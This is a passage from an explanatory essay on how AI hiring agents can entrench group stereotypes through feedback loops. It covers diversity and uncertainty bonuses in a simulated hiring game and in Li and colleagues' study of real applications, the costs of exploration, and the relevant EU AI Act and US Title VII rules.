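For the diversity bonus, the mayor of Toma City offers extra pay for variety. On top of the point for a successful hire, the consultant earns

1/(1 + earlier hires of that group in that class of job)

The first Weki hired into the doctors' class earns a full extra point, the second earns half a point and the third a third of a point. With this bonus, almost every model sorted the villages less than random hiring would, and less than people playing for the same bonus. Gemini remained biased. It had also shown the clearest signs of developing a new bias during the game, so the bonus failed on the model where success would have been most informative.

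The bonus is much larger than anything a model could learn about the villages. Suppose an agent has hired six Tufas into the doctors' class, all successfully, and no Wekis. Under the Beta(1,1) starting point used earlier, it expects the following from its next hire.

| | Another Tufa | A first Weki |
|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of success | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Bonus | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Expected total | 1.02 | 1.50 |

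The agent picks the Tufa without the bonus and the Weki with it, though its beliefs are the same in both cases. With the bonus, it would prefer the Weki unless it thought a Tufa's chance of success was at least 86 percentage points higher.

The bonus also directly rewards a low stratification index. If each class of job has ten vacancies, giving them all to one village earns 2.9 bonus points, while splitting them 3, 3, 2 and 2 earns 6.7. Over the whole game, an even spread is worth about 15 extra points, compared with about 36 from successful hires. Spreading the jobs as evenly as possible would give an index of about 0.03, compared with 0.25 for random hiring. A model that scores below the random baseline has therefore followed its instructions well, but we can't tell whether it views Wekis any more favorably.

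The prompts support the same conclusion. They described the bonus, but the published message after each hire reported only the point for success, so the models apparently responded to the description alone.

An agent's beliefs may still have changed, since an even spread gives it some results from every village. Researchers could test this by withdrawing the bonus after forty rounds and checking whether the sorting returns, or by asking the model to estimate each village's success rate with and without the bonus.

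### What happened to people's stereotypes

In *Costly Exploration*, Bai and colleagues measured both choices and beliefs. They randomly assigned 807 people to the ordinary hiring game or to one of three altered versions. One version added a bonus for variety. Another lowered everyone's chance of success (to 10 per cent, according to Wu and colleagues, who reused the data) so that players would rarely succeed and have no favourite to stick to. The last version used an imaginary travel restriction to make two of the four groups unavailable in most rounds, which forced players to try the others.

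The table shows how much each version differed from the ordinary game. Higher entropy means players spread the groups more evenly across jobs, and a shorter distance means they saw the groups as more alike in warmth and competence. The last row comes from the earlier experiment with the random mayor.

| Change to the game | Entropy of choices | Distance between stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for variety | +0.39 | −0.34 |
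| Lower success rate | +0.40 | −0.69 |
| Two groups usually unavailable | +0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random hiring (earlier experiment) | +0.48 | −0.34 |

The two columns use different scales. Judging by the published margins of error, the three remedies changed choices by roughly 1.3 to 1.7 standard deviations, but stereotypes by only 0.2 to 0.5. The effects on stereotypes were still statistically significant, though only narrowly for the bonus (p = 0.012) and the travel restriction (p = 0.029). They are also more interesting than the effects on choices. A bonus for variety will obviously lead to more varied choices, and people can't keep choosing a group that isn't available, but neither remedy involved telling players what to think of Wekis. The pattern also held when participants said whom they would hire in future.

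Lowering the success rate reduced the distance between stereotypes twice as much as random hiring had, so more even exposure can't be the whole explanation. Players may have rated the groups more similarly partly because they saw nearly everyone fail and thought badly of all the groups.

No employer would make its staff fail nine times in ten to correct a stereotype, but Bai and colleagues suggest a milder version in which employers assess candidates with harder tasks, so that early success is less likely. They expect institutions to resist paying for demographic diversity, and they see ethical problems in withholding opportunities from randomly chosen groups. Instead, they propose studying events that have already restricted people's choices, such as pandemic travel bans.

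### An uncertainty bonus for real job applications

The diversity bonus depends on how often an employer has hired from a group. An employer can instead base the bonus on how uncertain it is about an individual applicant. Li, Raymond and Bergman tested this in *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), using 88,666 applications made to a large American company between 2016 and 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company rejected 95 per cent of applicants after reading their résumés, and about one interview in ten led to a hire.

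They built two models to choose whom to interview. Both predicted an applicant's chance of being hired, meaning that the company would make an offer and the applicant would accept it. The first model picked the applicants with the best predictions. This is pure exploitation, and the researchers believe that most commercial hiring software works the same way. The second used the upper confidence bound method, or UCB, and ranked applicants by

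predicted chance + 1.96 × B

where B grows with how unusual an applicant is among those whom the company has already interviewed. The full formula combines every trait in the data, including degrees, work history, race and gender. In a simplified version with one yes-or-no trait,

B = √((1 − q)/(nq))

where n is the number of past interviewees and q is the share of them with the trait. Suppose the company has interviewed 1,000 people, 50 of whom studied theatre. A theatre graduate then gets a bonus of 0.27. If 500 of them had studied theatre, the bonus would be 0.06. It also shrinks as results come in. After 4,000 interviews with the same 5 per cent share, it would be about half as large.

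Li and colleagues trained both models on the applications from 2016 and 2017, then had them choose among those from 2018 and 2019. They also tested a version of the second model without access to race, ethnicity or gender, and a version of the first whose selections had to match the make-up of the applicant pool, which was about 13 per cent Black or Hispanic.

| Who or what chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
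|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Prediction only | 4.2% | 32% |
| Prediction and uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 27% |
| The same, without race, ethnicity or gender | 14% | slightly below 27% |
| Prediction only, with a quota | about 13% | about 10% |

Both main models made much better selections than the recruiters and chose more women, though neither was designed to increase diversity. But the model that relied only on predictions cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half, while the model with the uncertainty bonus more than doubled it.

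Much of the extra representation depended on the model's access to race and ethnicity. Without this information, the Black and Hispanic share was 14 per cent, close to their share of applicants and still above the recruiters' figure. An uncertainty bonus can therefore help without using group identity, but in this company it helped much less than when the model had that information.

### How far to trust the hiring figures

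Li and colleagues tested the models on old applications, and the models never decided who got an interview. That creates the one-sided feedback problem again, so the researchers used the results of similar applicants who got interviews to estimate how rejected applicants would have done. The estimate would be too high if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data didn't record.

The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. If recruiters could see hidden quality, the few applicants who got past a strict recruiter should have done better at interview than those who got past a lenient one, but they didn't. Among applicants who were interviewed, those the models rated highest also did better than those the recruiters rated highest.

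"Quality" here means the company wanted to hire the person, and its interviewers may have had prejudices of their own. Data on job performance would be better evidence, but only 296 people in the training data had performance ratings. In this small and selective sample, people the models scored higher had somewhat better ratings, but people the recruiters preferred did not.

The test may also overstate how long a live system would keep exploring. The models could learn only from applicants the recruiters had interviewed. If a model selected 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed 5 of them, the model learned from only those 5. Its estimates for theatre graduates stayed more uncertain than they would have been in real use, so it kept giving these applicants large bonuses.

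Li and colleagues attribute the quota's poor result to its rigidity, since it required about one Black or Hispanic interviewee from every 100 applicants, regardless of who had applied. But the company interviewed nearly six people per 100 applicants, so even if that one interviewee never got the job, the share of interviewees hired would fall only from 32 to about 27 per cent. Most of the drop to 10 per cent must have another cause, perhaps that the quota also restricted choices among White and Asian applicants. The result is weak evidence about a quota that an employer could meet over a whole year.

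### The price of exploring

The bonus lowered the estimated share of interviewees hired from 32 to 27 per cent. This drop is modest and may be temporary, since the two models' results were about equal by the end of the sixteen months. However, the estimates were too noisy to show a significant difference at any point.

Li and colleagues found no sign that either model had learned much over the period, so they ran a simulation in which Black applicants steadily improved until the company would have hired every one of them. The model with the uncertainty bonus detected the improvement much sooner than the one without it, because it was already selecting Black applicants for interviews. When the researchers instead made a minority group's quality fall, the same model selected far fewer of its members. Unlike a quota, exploration gives a group the chance to prove itself without guaranteeing it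 a number of places if the results are poor.

Wu and colleagues' diversity bonus has a bigger downside when groups really are suited to different jobs. In a version of the game where each village had its own best kind of work, the bonus lowered the success rate by discouraging correct choices. Wu and colleagues warn that real groups may differ in this way for reasons such as education.

The loss depends on how well the decision-maker would otherwise have done. In the earlier game with unequal villages, for example, the models could hardly tell which village was best at a job, so they had almost no advantage to lose.

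The bonus also distorts hiring less in a longer game. Suppose an employer knows that Tufas succeed 90 per cent of the time at a certain job and Wekis 75 per cent. The bonus can justify at most six Weki hires, since the seventh would earn only 1/7 of a point, less than the 0.15 the employer expects to lose by not hiring a Tufa. Those six hires are a serious distortion in a game of ten hires but not in a game of a thousand.

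If the groups differ because of schooling, the employer can reduce the cost by looking at schooling directly. It can then try well-qualified Wekis instead of Wekis in general.

### Who bears the risk

The company in *Hiring as Exploration* would mainly need staff time for its experiments with interviews, and applicants who failed those interviews would lose little. Experimenting with hiring itself is riskier. Suppose 90 per cent of the hospital's top-ranked applicants succeed in the job, compared with 80 per cent of randomly chosen qualified applicants. Every 100 random hires would then produce ten more failures than 100 top-ranked hires. Those failures would harm patients and colleagues as well as the people who fail, some of whom will have left other jobs.

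The hospital can limit the damage by experimenting less, but it then learns more slowly. If it hires 1,000 people a year, filling 5 per cent of posts at random would cause about five extra failures annually. Hiring 100 people from each village this way would take four years, and would be enough to estimate the difference between the villages to within about 11 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 3 points would take more than half a century. It is better to experiment with interviews, paid trials and tests of actual work, because an employer can run more of them and a failure does less harm.

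An experiment can hurt the people it is supposed to help. In Liu and colleagues' model of lending, a bank that experiments by lending to people it considers unlikely to repay may leave them with worse credit scores, even if what it learns benefits others in their group.

Exploration also harms the people it displaces. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, Asian applicants received 57 per cent of interviews from the recruiters but only 43 per cent from the model with the uncertainty bonus. So many applicants were Asian that being Asian reduced the bonus. Without race, ethnicity and gender in the data, the Asian share rose to 63 per cent and the White share fell from 33 to 23 per cent. An Asian applicant who lost an interview because their background was common could fairly object that this was not their fault.

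An employer may also pay for knowledge that mostly benefits others, as in the market Komiyama and Noda model. This is an argument for sharing the cost, for example through a public subsidy. Li and colleagues add that an exploring firm gains partly by finding good people its competitors overlook, and that this advantage would shrink if every firm explored.

### Acting later in the loop

An employer can change what its software learns from its hiring decisions without changing the decisions themselves. The simplest step is to avoid treating rejected applicants as failures, which is why Li and colleagues trained their models only on applicants who had been interviewed. Police data require a different correction, such as discarding some of the crimes found in heavily patrolled districts, as Ensign and colleagues do. Neither method can provide outcomes for people who were never chosen.

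Another possible remedy, for an agent that keeps its memory in a file, is to empty the file from time to time. The agent would lose its accumulated preference for Tufas, along with anything useful it had learned, and a different village might get lucky in the next run. The advantages would roughly even out over many resets if the agent had no inherited preference, but with even a slight one, the same village could keep winning. Nobody seems to have tested such resets, and they wouldn't help applicants who were unlucky in the current run.

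Telling people that an arrangement arose by chance may also correct the beliefs they form when they see it. This is plausible because explaining the cause reduced bias in the experiments with children, but no one has tried it with an AI system's allocations. Once a stereotype has come true because Wekis have stopped training, exploration and honest records will not be enough. Employers or governments then have to restore the reward for training. Coate and Loury showed that a quota can do that or make the problem worse.

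### The European rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, explicitly addresses this problem in high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take measures against any such loops. Annex III classifies recruitment software as high-risk.

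The rule doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Developers therefore have little official guidance on what counts as doing enough about a feedback loop.

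The rule may not cover some systems even after it takes effect. If a private employer's system is on the market by December 2027, the high-risk rules will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. A hiring agent could add to its memory every day without any change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

The phrase "continue to learn" is also ambiguous. It clearly covers a model whose weights change during use. It less clearly covers the hospital's agent, whose weights stay fixed while its notes change. But the rule refers to systems, not models, and an agent that chooses differently because of its notes has learned in the ordinary sense. A vendor that retrains its software every year could argue that each version is a new system that doesn't learn after release. Article 10 may cover that case, since it requires developers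 to examine training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs.

Article 15 deals mainly with accuracy, robustness and security, so *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one way the data a model receives can drift from its training data. Drift is only part of the problem, because a loop can be stable and accurate but still unjust, as when a stereotype has come true. In a student thesis, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) argues that the Act is better suited to bias as a technical fault than to discrimination as a legal wrong, and that it leaves a gap in how it covers bias that emerges in use.

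To compare groups, an employer has to know who belongs to which, but European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity. The AI Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus amended the Act to extend this permission, with the same safeguards, to the organisations that use those systems, which should help auditors.

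### American limits on group preferences

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law on discrimination at work, covers two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate impact means using a practice that appears neutral but disadvantages one of these groups without a sufficient business reason. Li and colleagues point out that removing group information from an algorithm addresses disparate treatment, while a quota addresses disparate impact. But a quota also treats people differently because of their group.

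Wu and colleagues' most effective remedy has the same problem. A bonus for hiring a Weki is harmless in Toma City, but a real employer that set its software to favor applicants of a particular race would risk a lawsuit. In cases from 1979 and 1987, the Supreme Court allowed some voluntary affirmative action plans, but only to correct a marked imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs and without unduly harming other workers. Since 1991, Title VII has also banned employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex. If a court treated a résumé score as such a test, an uncertainty bonus that used race might break that rule. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof when they sue.

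The uncertainty bonus is much easier to defend legally when it leaves out race, ethnicity and gender. It then rewards an unusual degree or career and applies the same formula to everyone. Random selection from qualified applicants also gives each person the same chance. American law therefore leaves employers some ways to explore, although the methods that worked best in the experiments are the hardest to use legally.

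The federal government has withdrawn much of the pressure to look for unequal results. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. The order couldn't repeal Title VII, so workers can still sue on these grounds themselves, and states have their own laws.

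An employer may never have intended the bias that arises from an AI agent's own hiring decisions. If the agent can see applicants' race and favours one group because of early successes, a rejected applicant might claim disparate treatment, though it isn't settled how courts should judge the intent behind software's choices. If the agent relies on indirect clues such as schools or postcodes, a disparate impact claim fits better. To prove disparate impact, applicants need selection rates for whole groups. A federal agency can demand those figures during an investigation, but a rejected applicant usually knows only the result of their own application.
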